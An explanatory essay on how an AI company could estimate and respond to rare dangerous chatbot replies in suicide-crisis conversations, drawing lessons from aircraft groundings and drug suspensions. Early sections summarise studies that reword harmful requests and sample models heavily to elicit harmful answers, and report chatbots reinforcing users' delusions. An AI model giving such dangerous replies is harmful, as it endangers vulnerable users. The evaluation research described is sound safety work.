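Suppose 1% of the imaginary chatbot's 750,000 crisis conversations resemble the fatal one, and 2% of replies in them are dangerous. The model then gives about 150 dangerous replies in 50 weeks. Nobody can ethically test how many of those replies lead to a death, and the one known death gives only a loose estimate of between 1 in 5,900 and 1 in 27. The remaining uncertainty is about what people do after a dangerous reply. Without waiting for another death, the company can measure how often the model gives dangerous replies and reduce that rate.

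The 2% is useful only if it holds across the different ways people might say the same thing, and it may not. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 went from roughly one harmful answer in a million to 19 in 100. Engineers who replayed only the original wording could badly overestimate or underestimate the danger, so they need to replay many variants.

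Tests of how often a harm will recur need many replies to each prompt. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Tests on suicide have used far fewer repetitions. In one study, researchers asked three chatbots each of 30 questions 100 times in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. Asking a question 100 times is enough to find a failure that happens one time in 20 but will usually miss one that happens one time in 1,000.

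### Forecasting failures too rare to see

No company can run billions of test conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Their method uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behavior. This probability is tiny for most prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts where it is highest. The highest probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, and they found that it rises predictably.

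The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of prompts. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the line predicts about 1 in 180 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1 in 50 for the riskiest in 100,000. A company that saw only the results for the first 1,000 prompts would have little idea that a user could send one with a 2% chance of failure.

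Jones and colleagues tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

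Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for events this rare, but the tests differed from the case of a user's death in three ways. The largest simulated deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from 1,000 test conversations to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas people in distress may write quite differently from anything in a company's test set. To save computing time, most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, so they missed the same advice worded differently.

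Later work has reduced the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer, as judged by another AI model. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correct for the change. For example, if the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, that answer counts as one-fiftieth. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version of itself, measure failures where they are common and extrapolate back to the original. They report needing up to 30 times fewer samples, though on one small model. Both methods could mislead if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original, and both need access to the model's weights, which outside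 investigators rarely have.

OpenAI has tested a method that comes closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They then compared the rate of bad replies with the rate after release. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), although the estimate for one behavior was 21 times too low. The method cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The imaginary chatbot's 150 dangerous replies in a billion conversations would therefore be far too rare to measure in a random sample. A sample of 100,000 drawn only from its crisis conversations would contain about 20. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of targeted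 sampling, with a correction afterward, as future work.

Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat predicted real failure rates to within a factor of about three on average. But about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they poorly represent months of confiding in a chatbot. For long conversations, outsiders have to simulate the user. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and other older models. These rates are useful for comparing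 models, but multiplying them by the number of real users would not predict harm, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases.

A single death can show that a failure is possible, and replaying the conversation can sometimes show how it happens, but neither shows how often. To estimate how often the model fails, a company can search its logs for similar conversations and test how the model responds to them, which may take days. Learning how often a dangerous reply leads to a death would require following what happened to the users, which the company cannot do for most of them.

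## How aviation authorities decide to ground an aircraft type

Aviation authorities also have to decide after a single accident, with a poor estimate of how likely another is. They have more to guide them than an AI company does, including a written legal test, a formula for the risk and decades of earlier decisions. Their record is still uneven. The FAA left the 737 MAX flying for more than four months after a 2018 crash that killed 189 people, but in 2024 it grounded part of the MAX fleet a day after an accident that killed nobody.

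### The legal test

The FAA usually acts through an airworthiness directive, a rule that binds everyone who operates the affected aircraft. Under section 39.5 of Title 14, in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues a directive when it finds both that "an unsafe condition exists in the product" and that other products of the same design probably have the condition or will develop it.

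Neither finding requires a minimum number of accidents or a proven cause. If an engine falls off during takeoff, the aircraft was unsafe, whatever the reason. It is harder to show that other aircraft are likely to share the condition. The evidence may come from the design, maintenance records or inspections of a few aircraft of the same type. A crash in which a pilot flew a sound aircraft into a mountain would not meet the test, however many people died.

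When the legal test is met, the FAA may act, but it does not have to ground the aircraft type. A directive can require an inspection within a year, a new page in the flight manual or a repair before the next flight. The agency can also suspend a type certificate, its approval of the design, or issue an emergency order, as it did for the 737 MAX. Its choice depends largely on how much risk it expects until a fix is in place.

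### How the FAA estimates the risk

FAA engineers estimate that risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. A draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, meant to replace the 2011 edition, explains the steps. Engineers define the fault and the accident it could cause, then multiply:

fleet risk = *F* × *U* × *N* × *T* × *CP* × *FIR* × *EO*

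*F* is how often the fault occurs per flight hour. *U* is the daily flight hours per aircraft, *N* (Σ in the handbook) is the number of aircraft, and *T* is the number of days. Together, these three give the exposure. *CP*, the conditional probability, is the chance that the fault leads to the accident. *FIR*, the fatal injury ratio, is the share of occupants typically killed in such an accident, and *EO* is the number of people on board. The result is the expected number of deaths. For aircraft with fewer than 150 occupants, engineers leave out *EO* and get "weighted events", where 1 roughly means one accident that kills everyone aboard.

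Fleet risk grows with the number of aircraft, so a rare and dangerous type could look acceptable. Engineers therefore also calculate individual risk, the chance per flight hour that the fault kills a given person on board:

individual risk = *F* × *CP* × *FIR*

The draft compares both measures with guidelines:

| Measure | Guideline | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the fleet's remaining life, if nobody fixes the fault | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | Whether the fault is a safety issue |
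| Individual risk, if nobody fixes the fault | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Whether the fault is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk while the fix is under way | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events | How long the fix may take |
| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | 1 death, or 0.0067 weighted events | How long the first response may take |
| Individual risk while the fix is under way | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Whether to consider urgent action |
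| Individual risk while the fix is under way | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Whether to carry passengers at all |

In the handbook's worked example, a capacitor in an imaginary airliner's entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, or about once per million hours. One of the nine burned through its case. Engineers judge that 1 in 20 such burn-throughs would start an uncontrollable fire and that 90% of those fires would bring the aircraft down, so *CP* is 1/9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.005. With an average of 335 aircraft flying 2.1 hours a day for 33 years, they expect about nine more short circuits and 0.03 weighted events, which is above the guideline of 0.02, so the fault needs a mandatory fix. But the individual risk is only 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, and the risk during the two years needed to replace the parts is 0.003 weighted events, so the aircraft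 can keep flying in the meantime.

The formula resembles the previous section's formula for a chatbot, which used crisis conversations instead of flight hours. The handbook also covers faults that are always present, such as a design error in every aircraft. For these, engineers count another event that must happen before the error does damage. For a fault in a model's weights, that event would be the kind of conversation that triggers it.

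TARAM sets no threshold at which the FAA must ground an aircraft, and even the draft's highest guideline is advisory. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the method in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). They reported that only the FAA's head, the Administrator, can ground an aircraft and has a great deal of latitude in deciding, and that engineers have no specific thresholds for grounding. They also found that the agency's guidance relied on single best estimates without fully accounting for uncertainty, and that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method. Both weaknesses matter most after a first accident, when the inputs are mostly guesses.

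### The 737 MAX after its first crash

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight that sensor was faulty. The software could push the nose down for up to 10 seconds, pause when the pilots countered it, and start again five seconds later.

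The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 requiring airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on recognizing the problem and switching off the motor that moved the tail's stabilizer. The directive did not mention MCAS. In its final report, published in September 2020, the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee found that the FAA had removed the name from its draft of the directive. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken about 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or airlines.

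In early December, FAA engineers ran a TARAM analysis. They assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly even with the directive in force. They expected that, without a change to MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet projected to reach 4,800 aircraft. An FAA review board considered the analysis on December 11. Boeing expected to have new software by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

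Most of the 15 forecast crashes lay decades away, not in the months before the fix, so the forecast alone does not make that decision indefensible. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the forecast came to about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. The fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft at the time, so the chance of a crash in the seven months before July was about 1 in 40. At 3,000 flight hours a year per aircraft, the individual risk was about 1 in 30 million per flight hour, below even the guideline for a safety issue.

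The forecast also gave grounds for stopping. A 1-in-40 chance of a crash that kills about 190 people means 4.5 expected deaths before the fix, above the draft handbook's guideline of 3 and well above the stricter guideline of 1 for preventing a second catastrophe. The forecast also assumed that only 1 in 100 pilots would respond wrongly. If 10 in 100 had, the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in five. The draft handbook now recommends testing high and low values for this kind of assumption.

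FAA officials gave two main defenses. Stephen Dickson, who became Administrator in 2019, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. But he later wrote that the FAA had decided by the time of the November directive that MCAS needed a design change. Ali Bahrami, then in charge of aviation safety, argued that "pilots are part of the system" and that designers routinely rely on them. Every airliner does rely on its pilots, but that is a weak reason to rely on them against a fault that had just overwhelmed a crew. In February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off".

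On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft since the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew had switched off the stabilizer motor, as the directive instructed, but then could not move the stabilizer by hand. The instruction was based on an emergency in which pilots could still do so.

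After the second crash, the FAA could also have checked its estimate against the actual crash rate. Even if all 387 aircraft had flown since the type entered service in May 2017, the fleet would have flown only about 2 million hours. Two crashes in that time give an individual risk of about 1 in 1 million per flight hour, nearly 30 times the estimate. Even the bottom of the 95% interval is about three times the estimate.

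### The grounding and the return

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and European regulators followed on March 12. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on March 13, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities with the earlier Lion Air crash. The authorities had much the same facts, but European regulators acted because they could not rule out a shared cause, while the FAA waited for evidence of one.

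The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. Its directive required airlines to install new flight control software, in which MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Airlines also had to install new display software so that a warning of disagreement between the sensors worked on every aircraft. Before the grounding, it had worked on less than 20% of them. Before returning each aircraft to service, airlines had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly the aircraft without passengers. Pilots needed new simulator training. European regulators approved the aircraft in January 2021 after their own review.

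Once the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX, it had to approve the whole system around MCAS again, and it found other things to fix. Much of the resulting work went beyond the fault that caused the crashes. It included changes to the wiring, which had played no part in them.

### Stops after one event

The FAA grounded the DC-10 after one accident, decades before it grounded the 737 MAX. On May 25, 1979, the left engine and its pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people aboard and two on the ground. The FAA first ordered inspections and let aircraft that passed them fly again. But inspectors kept finding damaged pylons, including on aircraft that had already passed, and on June 6 the agency suspended the DC-10's type certificate.

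The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to maintenance. American had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon together, which could crack the structure. Continental had damaged its own DC-10s in a similar way. The FAA ended the suspension on July 13, after 37 days, with new rules for inspection and maintenance. Many aircraft shared the danger because airlines had handled them in the same way, although the main fault was not in the approved design.

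On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until airlines had inspected them, which it expected to take four to eight hours per aircraft. Alaska and United soon reported loose hardware on other aircraft. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing before the flight. The grounding lasted longer than the FAA had first suggested because the agency wanted the results of 40 trial inspections before approving an inspection method. It approved one on January 24, and the first aircraft returned to service two days later.

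The crash of UPS Flight 2976 on November 4, 2025 closely resembled the one in Chicago. The left engine and pylon separated from an MD-11 freighter, a successor to the DC-10, as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground. Four days later, the FAA banned the MD-11 from flying. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet's Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025) reported that the agency considered the condition "likely to exist" in other aircraft of the type, though investigators were still looking for the cause. The directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, prohibited flight until operators had inspected and corrected each aircraft by an approved method. No approved method existed yet, so the ban was open-ended. The FAA later replaced the directive with a rule that extended the ban to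 the remaining DC-10s.

In January 2026 the NTSB reported fatigue cracks in a bearing that helped attach the pylon to the wing, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. The NTSB also disclosed that Boeing had told operators in 2011 about four earlier failures of this part on three aircraft, and had judged that they would not endanger flight. The part had therefore failed before the Louisville crash, but without causing a catastrophe. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a record of earlier conversations in which the model made the same mistake and nobody died.

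The ban lasted about six months. In May 2026, the FAA approved Boeing's procedure, which required airlines to replace a structural component before flying the aircraft again. In April, McGarvey (2026), who represents Louisville in Congress, had urged the agency to ground the MD-11 permanently. FedEx gradually returned its MD-11s to service, while UPS had already retired its own in January (AirlineGeeks, *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights*). FedEx now plans to retire the type by 2032 (BNN Bloomberg, *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement*, 2026).

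The grounding of Airbus A320s that same month is the case closest to a software rollback. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 15 people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a recent version of its software. On November 28, Airbus alerted airlines, and the European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive covering about 6,000 aircraft. It required airlines to install a safe computer or software version before each aircraft's next passenger flight. For most aircraft, that meant reloading the previous software version, which took a few hours. About 1,000 older aircraft were expected to need new hardware. By December 1, fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft still needed the fix.

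EASA's order took effect almost immediately, but EASA issued it 29 days after the incident. Thousands of aircraft flew with the vulnerable software in the meantime, because nobody yet knew that the software was the likely cause.

### Air India 171

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed into buildings seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. It was the first fatal crash of a 787, a type that the FAA had grounded in 2013 over battery fires. No major authority grounded the type after the crash. India's regulator ordered extra checks of Air India's 787s the next day and reported within a week that the checks had revealed no major safety concern.

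India's accident investigators published a preliminary report a month after the crash. According to the flight recorder, the fuel switches for the two engines had moved to "cutoff" about a second apart, just after takeoff. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The report did not determine why the switches had moved, and it recommended no action to other operators of the aircraft or its engines.

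The FAA had already identified one possible shared fault. In 2018, it warned that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches might be disengaged, but decided that this was not an unsafe condition under Part 39. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspection because it was voluntary. After the preliminary report, India's regulator ordered airlines to check the switches, and Air India found no problems with the locks on its 787s. The FAA told other authorities that it still did not consider the switches unsafe.

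For the first two weeks, however, investigators had not read the recorders, and a fault common to all 787s remained possible. Authorities let more than 1,000 aircraft keep flying because the type had been in service for about 14 years without a fatal crash. That record was good evidence that any such fault was rare, but weaker evidence against a fault that had developed with age or after a recent change.

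### What separated the cases

| Case | Deaths | Time from event to stop | Reason to suspect a shared fault | Length of stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | 273 | 12 days | Damage found on other aircraft | 37 days |
| 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | 189, then 157 | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | Known weakness in the software design | 20 months |
| 737 MAX 9, 2024 | 0 | 1 day | Same panel on other aircraft | About 3 weeks |
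| MD-11, 2025 | 15 | 4 days | Same pylon design | About 6 months |
| A320, 2025 | 0 | 29 days | Same software version | Hours to days for most aircraft |
| 787, 2025 | 260 | No stop | None established | None |

In each of these groundings, there was a physical reason to think that the next aircraft could fail in the same way. The number of deaths does not explain the decisions. Two of the fastest or widest groundings followed events that killed nobody, and the only type that kept flying throughout had suffered one of the deadliest crashes. For a chatbot, replaying the conversation can provide a similar reason to expect another failure, and this can be done within days.

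In 2018, however, the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX even though it suspected a shared fault. It had identified the faulty design within weeks, but new software was months away, and a grounding would have idled hundreds of new aircraft until then. A checklist seemed a less disruptive substitute. With the MAX 9 and the A320, authorities expected each aircraft to be out of service for only hours. The easier remedy made those groundings less disruptive, but it had no bearing on how dangerous the aircraft were. A fault that takes months to repair exposes people to the danger for longer if the aircraft keep flying, so the case for a grounding is often strongest when it would be most disruptive.

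The MD-11 is the clearest example of an authority accepting a long grounding with no fix expected soon. The decision was easier because the type carried freight for a few airlines, which had other aircraft. Even so, *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026) reports that the grounding hurt the quarterly results of FedEx, which had 29 MD-11s. Grounding the 787, by contrast, would have disrupted long-distance travel around the world.

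A company that leaves a faulty model running and adds a message urging users to call a crisis line is relying on people under extreme stress to respond correctly, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX checklist. The FAA at least estimated how often pilots would fail to do so, though it had little evidence for the estimate.

Grounding an aircraft type is easier to end than a stop to an AI system, because inspectors can clear aircraft one at a time and return each to service. Every copy of a faulty model has the same fault, so the developer has to change the version or the conditions of its use, and then judge the result for all users at once.

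## How medicines regulators decide to suspend a drug

Medicines regulators weigh a drug's harm against its benefit. A drug that kills a few patients may still be worth keeping, because patients may have no other treatment, whereas passengers can usually take another aircraft when an authority grounds one type. Regulators often have to start their assessment from a handful of reports.

### From one report to a signal

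In the US, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the eCFR, defines serious reactions to include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes. The company must investigate each case and report anything new within another 15 days. It reports other reactions quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly.

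A company's 15 days to report begin when it hears of the event, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. It must report events "whether or not considered drug related", and may still deny that its drug was responsible. Being able to deny responsibility makes reporting less risky for a company that expects to be in court, as the makers of chatbots now do.

Regulators next look for a signal, which the FDA's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005) defines as a concern about more adverse events than expected. Even one well-documented case can count as a signal, particularly if the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again or if it hardly ever happens without the drug.

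Regulators often cannot calculate how frequent a reaction is, because they don't know exactly how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. Instead, they compare reports with other reports:

reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction ÷ share of all drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose a database holds 500 reports about a drug, and 10 of them (2%) mention liver failure. If liver failure appears in 0.2% of reports for all drugs, the expected number is 1 and the ratio of observed to expected reports is 10. A related measure, the information component, compares the two on a logarithmic scale, where zero means they match. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, analysts usually require the lower end of the information component's 95% interval to be above zero, which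 keeps them from reading too much into two or three reports.

A high ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove harm. The FDA warns that publicity and lawsuits can prompt more reports, which raises the ratio even if patients' reactions have not changed. This distortion would be severe for chatbots, because each widely covered lawsuit would prompt other families to report suicides, while harms nobody had connected with a chatbot would go unreported.

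### The benefit-risk test and the ladder of restrictions

A drug may stay on the market as long as its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who take it, and there is no set maximum number of deaths. Regulators might accept a drug that kills 1 patient in 200 if it treats a cancer that would otherwise kill most of them, but they would not accept a hay fever tablet with a far lower risk of death.

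When new evidence changes the balance, regulators can often restore it without removing the drug. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, list several milder measures, including new warnings and letters to doctors. Together with the measures in the cases below, they form a rough ladder:

| Measure | What changes | Who can still get the drug |
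|---|---|---|
| New warning on the label, or a letter to doctors | Doctors and patients learn of the risk | Everyone who could before |
| Boxed warning | The FDA's most prominent warning heads the label | Everyone who could before |
| New contraindication or narrower indication | The label rules out some patients or uses | Mainly patients for whom the balance is still favorable |
| Restricted distribution | Doctors, pharmacies and patients must register and follow set checks | Only registered patients |
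| Pause or suspension | Supply or use stops while regulators review the evidence | Nobody, or nobody in the affected group |
| Withdrawal of approval | The company loses permission to sell the drug | Nobody, apart from rare exceptions |

Regulators can suspend a drug without trying milder measures first. They may do so at the start, when they know least, and replace the suspension with a restriction once they know who is at risk.

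### The record of 462 withdrawals

Onakpoya and colleagues examined the evidence that preceded past drug withdrawals. They searched the World Health Organization's lists of restricted drugs, regulators' websites, reference books and the medical literature for prescription medicines withdrawn because of suspected adverse reactions. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and graded the best evidence available before each drug was first withdrawn.

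Case reports were the evidence for withdrawing 330 of the 462 drugs (71%). Only 33 withdrawals had support from randomized trials or systematic reviews. The share based on case reports fell from 85% for withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% for those launched in the 1990s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

These figures do not show that a case report usually leads to a withdrawal, because Onakpoya and colleagues did not study drugs that stayed on sale despite similar reports. Their category of case reports could also include some stronger evidence, such as studies comparing affected patients with unaffected ones. Even so, regulators and companies have often withdrawn drugs without waiting for a formal study.

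Regulators have rarely withdrawn drugs quickly. The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and a quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Over the decades, first reports came sooner after launch, but the time from report to withdrawal was no shorter for drugs with early reports. Part of the delay was therefore in deciding what to do, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of judging whether a drug caused the reaction and to inconsistency among regulators. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The researchers recommended that regulators begin formal studies sooner and consider temporary suspensions or restrictions.

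Even three years would be too slow for a chatbot, because at the pace of OpenAI's updates described earlier, a company would have replaced the model about 15 times by then.

### Tysabri: a suspension and a restricted return

The FDA approved Tysabri (natalizumab), an infusion for multiple sclerosis, on November 23, 2004. The drug blocks immune cells, which attack the brain and spinal cord in this disease, from crossing from the blood into the brain. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, the responsible FDA division's account by Jones and Katz, reports that about 1,100 multiple sclerosis patients had taken the drug for at least a year by then. None had developed PML, a viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables patients.

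Soon afterward, two cases of PML were discovered. Both patients had taken Tysabri in a trial for more than two years, together with another drug that acts on the immune system, and one had died. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended Tysabri on February 28, 2005, according to NEJM Clinician. A third case, also fatal, was then found in a trial patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition. The FDA halted all the trials.

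Two cases mattered so much because PML almost never occurs in people with healthy immune systems. The cases were unlikely to be a coincidence, and the drug was an obvious explanation because it keeps immune cells out of the brain. The FDA still described the link as only potential when it announced the suspension.

The company re-examined its trial patients and found no more cases. There were three among roughly 3,000 treated patients, an estimated risk of about 1 in 1,000 (95% interval: 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340). But studies had found Tysabri about twice as effective as the available drugs at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. In March 2006, the FDA's advisory committee voted unanimously to bring it back, and the agency agreed on June 5, about 15 months after the suspension.

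The FDA allowed Tysabri back on the market with new limits on who could take it and how, although the drug itself was no safer. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* acknowledges that no one could predict who would get PML and that taking Tysabri on its own might not lower the risk. Patients were to take it without other immune-modifying drugs, and generally only if other treatments had failed or they could not tolerate them. They needed a brain scan before starting, then checkups at three months, at six months and every six months after that.

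Everyone involved also had to join a program called TOUCH. Staff at registered infusion centers go through a checklist with the patient before every dose. If any answer suggests a problem, they must withhold the infusion until the prescribing doctor specifically approves it. If a center doesn't return the checklist, the company generally stops sending the drug for that patient.

TOUCH also gave the FDA a count of both the cases and the patients treated, which it usually lacks. From this, the agency learned that the risk rises after two years of treatment and is higher in patients who have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. It is less clear how many infections the checklist prevented, and Jones and Katz ended their account of the program by asking whether it really helps.

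### Johnson & Johnson: six cases in 6.8 million doses

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) described six cases of a rare blood clot in the veins that drain the brain, combined with a low level of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Providers had given more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination, and one of them had died.

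Six cases in 6.8 million doses is a rate of about 1 in 1.1 million, with a 95% interval from 1 in 3.1 million to 1 in 520,000. The rate was higher among women of that age. If they received a quarter of the doses (an assumption for illustration), their rate was about 1 in 280,000.

The number of clots alone would have been weak evidence. If roughly 10 in a million people have a clot in these veins each year, two or three cases would occur by chance among 6.8 million people in two weeks. The cases stood out because the patients also had low platelets, a combination that is very rare in unvaccinated people.

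European regulators had faced a similar problem a month earlier with AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses related technology. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received 30 reports of clots of all kinds among about 5 million recipients and stated that this was no higher than the rate in the general population (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022, *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). The comparison was too broad to reveal an excess of one rare kind, clots with low platelets. In April, the EMA concluded that the label should list these as a very rare side effect. A chatbot company that compared all suicides among its users with the background rate could make the same mistake. It would do better to count a narrower category, such as deaths in which the person followed a plan that the chatbot had introduced.

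The US agencies also paused the vaccine to give doctors time to learn how to recognize and treat the condition, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, can be dangerous for patients who have it. Janet Woodcock, then acting head of the FDA, said the agencies needed to alert the public, according to The Hospitalist. The pause helped people who had already had the vaccine as well as those who had not.

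The agencies lifted the pause on April 23, after ten days. By then they knew of 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died. The number of doses had risen by less than a fifth, to about 8 million, while the number of known cases had more than doubled, which shows how incomplete a first count can be. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would cause about seven such cases but prevent about 300 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. The balance was much more favorable for older people, who had a higher risk from COVID-19 and a lower risk of clots.

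Use of the vaccine resumed with a warning and no age limit. In May 2022, the FDA restricted it to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine. By then, other vaccines were plentiful in the US, so most people had little to gain from accepting the extra risk.

### The harm a pause can do

Critics of both vaccine pauses feared the pauses would frighten people away from vaccination altogether. Jain and Lorgelly tested this by comparing 19 European countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine with nine that did not. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison, and the share with two doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. But people in the nine countries had heard the same news, so Jain and Lorgelly could have missed a loss of confidence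 that affected all of Europe.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of about 56,000 unvaccinated US adults. The share who were hesitant or opposed rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations and by 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. Some of the rise probably came from willing people getting vaccinated and leaving the group, which makes the trend hard to interpret, but the data show no sudden collapse in confidence.

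People's own accounts are less reassuring. About 48% of unvaccinated respondents told Salmon and colleagues that information about the pause made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43% said it made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) found a similar loss of confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but about three-quarters of its participants reported no change in their intentions toward the other two. Neither sample was representative, but Mishra and Dexter's result for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines is probably more accurate, because their form of question was less likely to exaggerate changes of mind.

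The CDC made an avoidable mistake by mentioning only "a small number of reports" of clots on its web page. When Salmon and colleagues asked participants for a number, 69% of a more skeptical group and 47% of a second group guessed 100 or more. Giving the actual figure might have spared some of them needless alarm. Among people who distrusted the CDC, 64% said the pause made them less willing to take a different vaccine, compared with 22% of those who trusted it.

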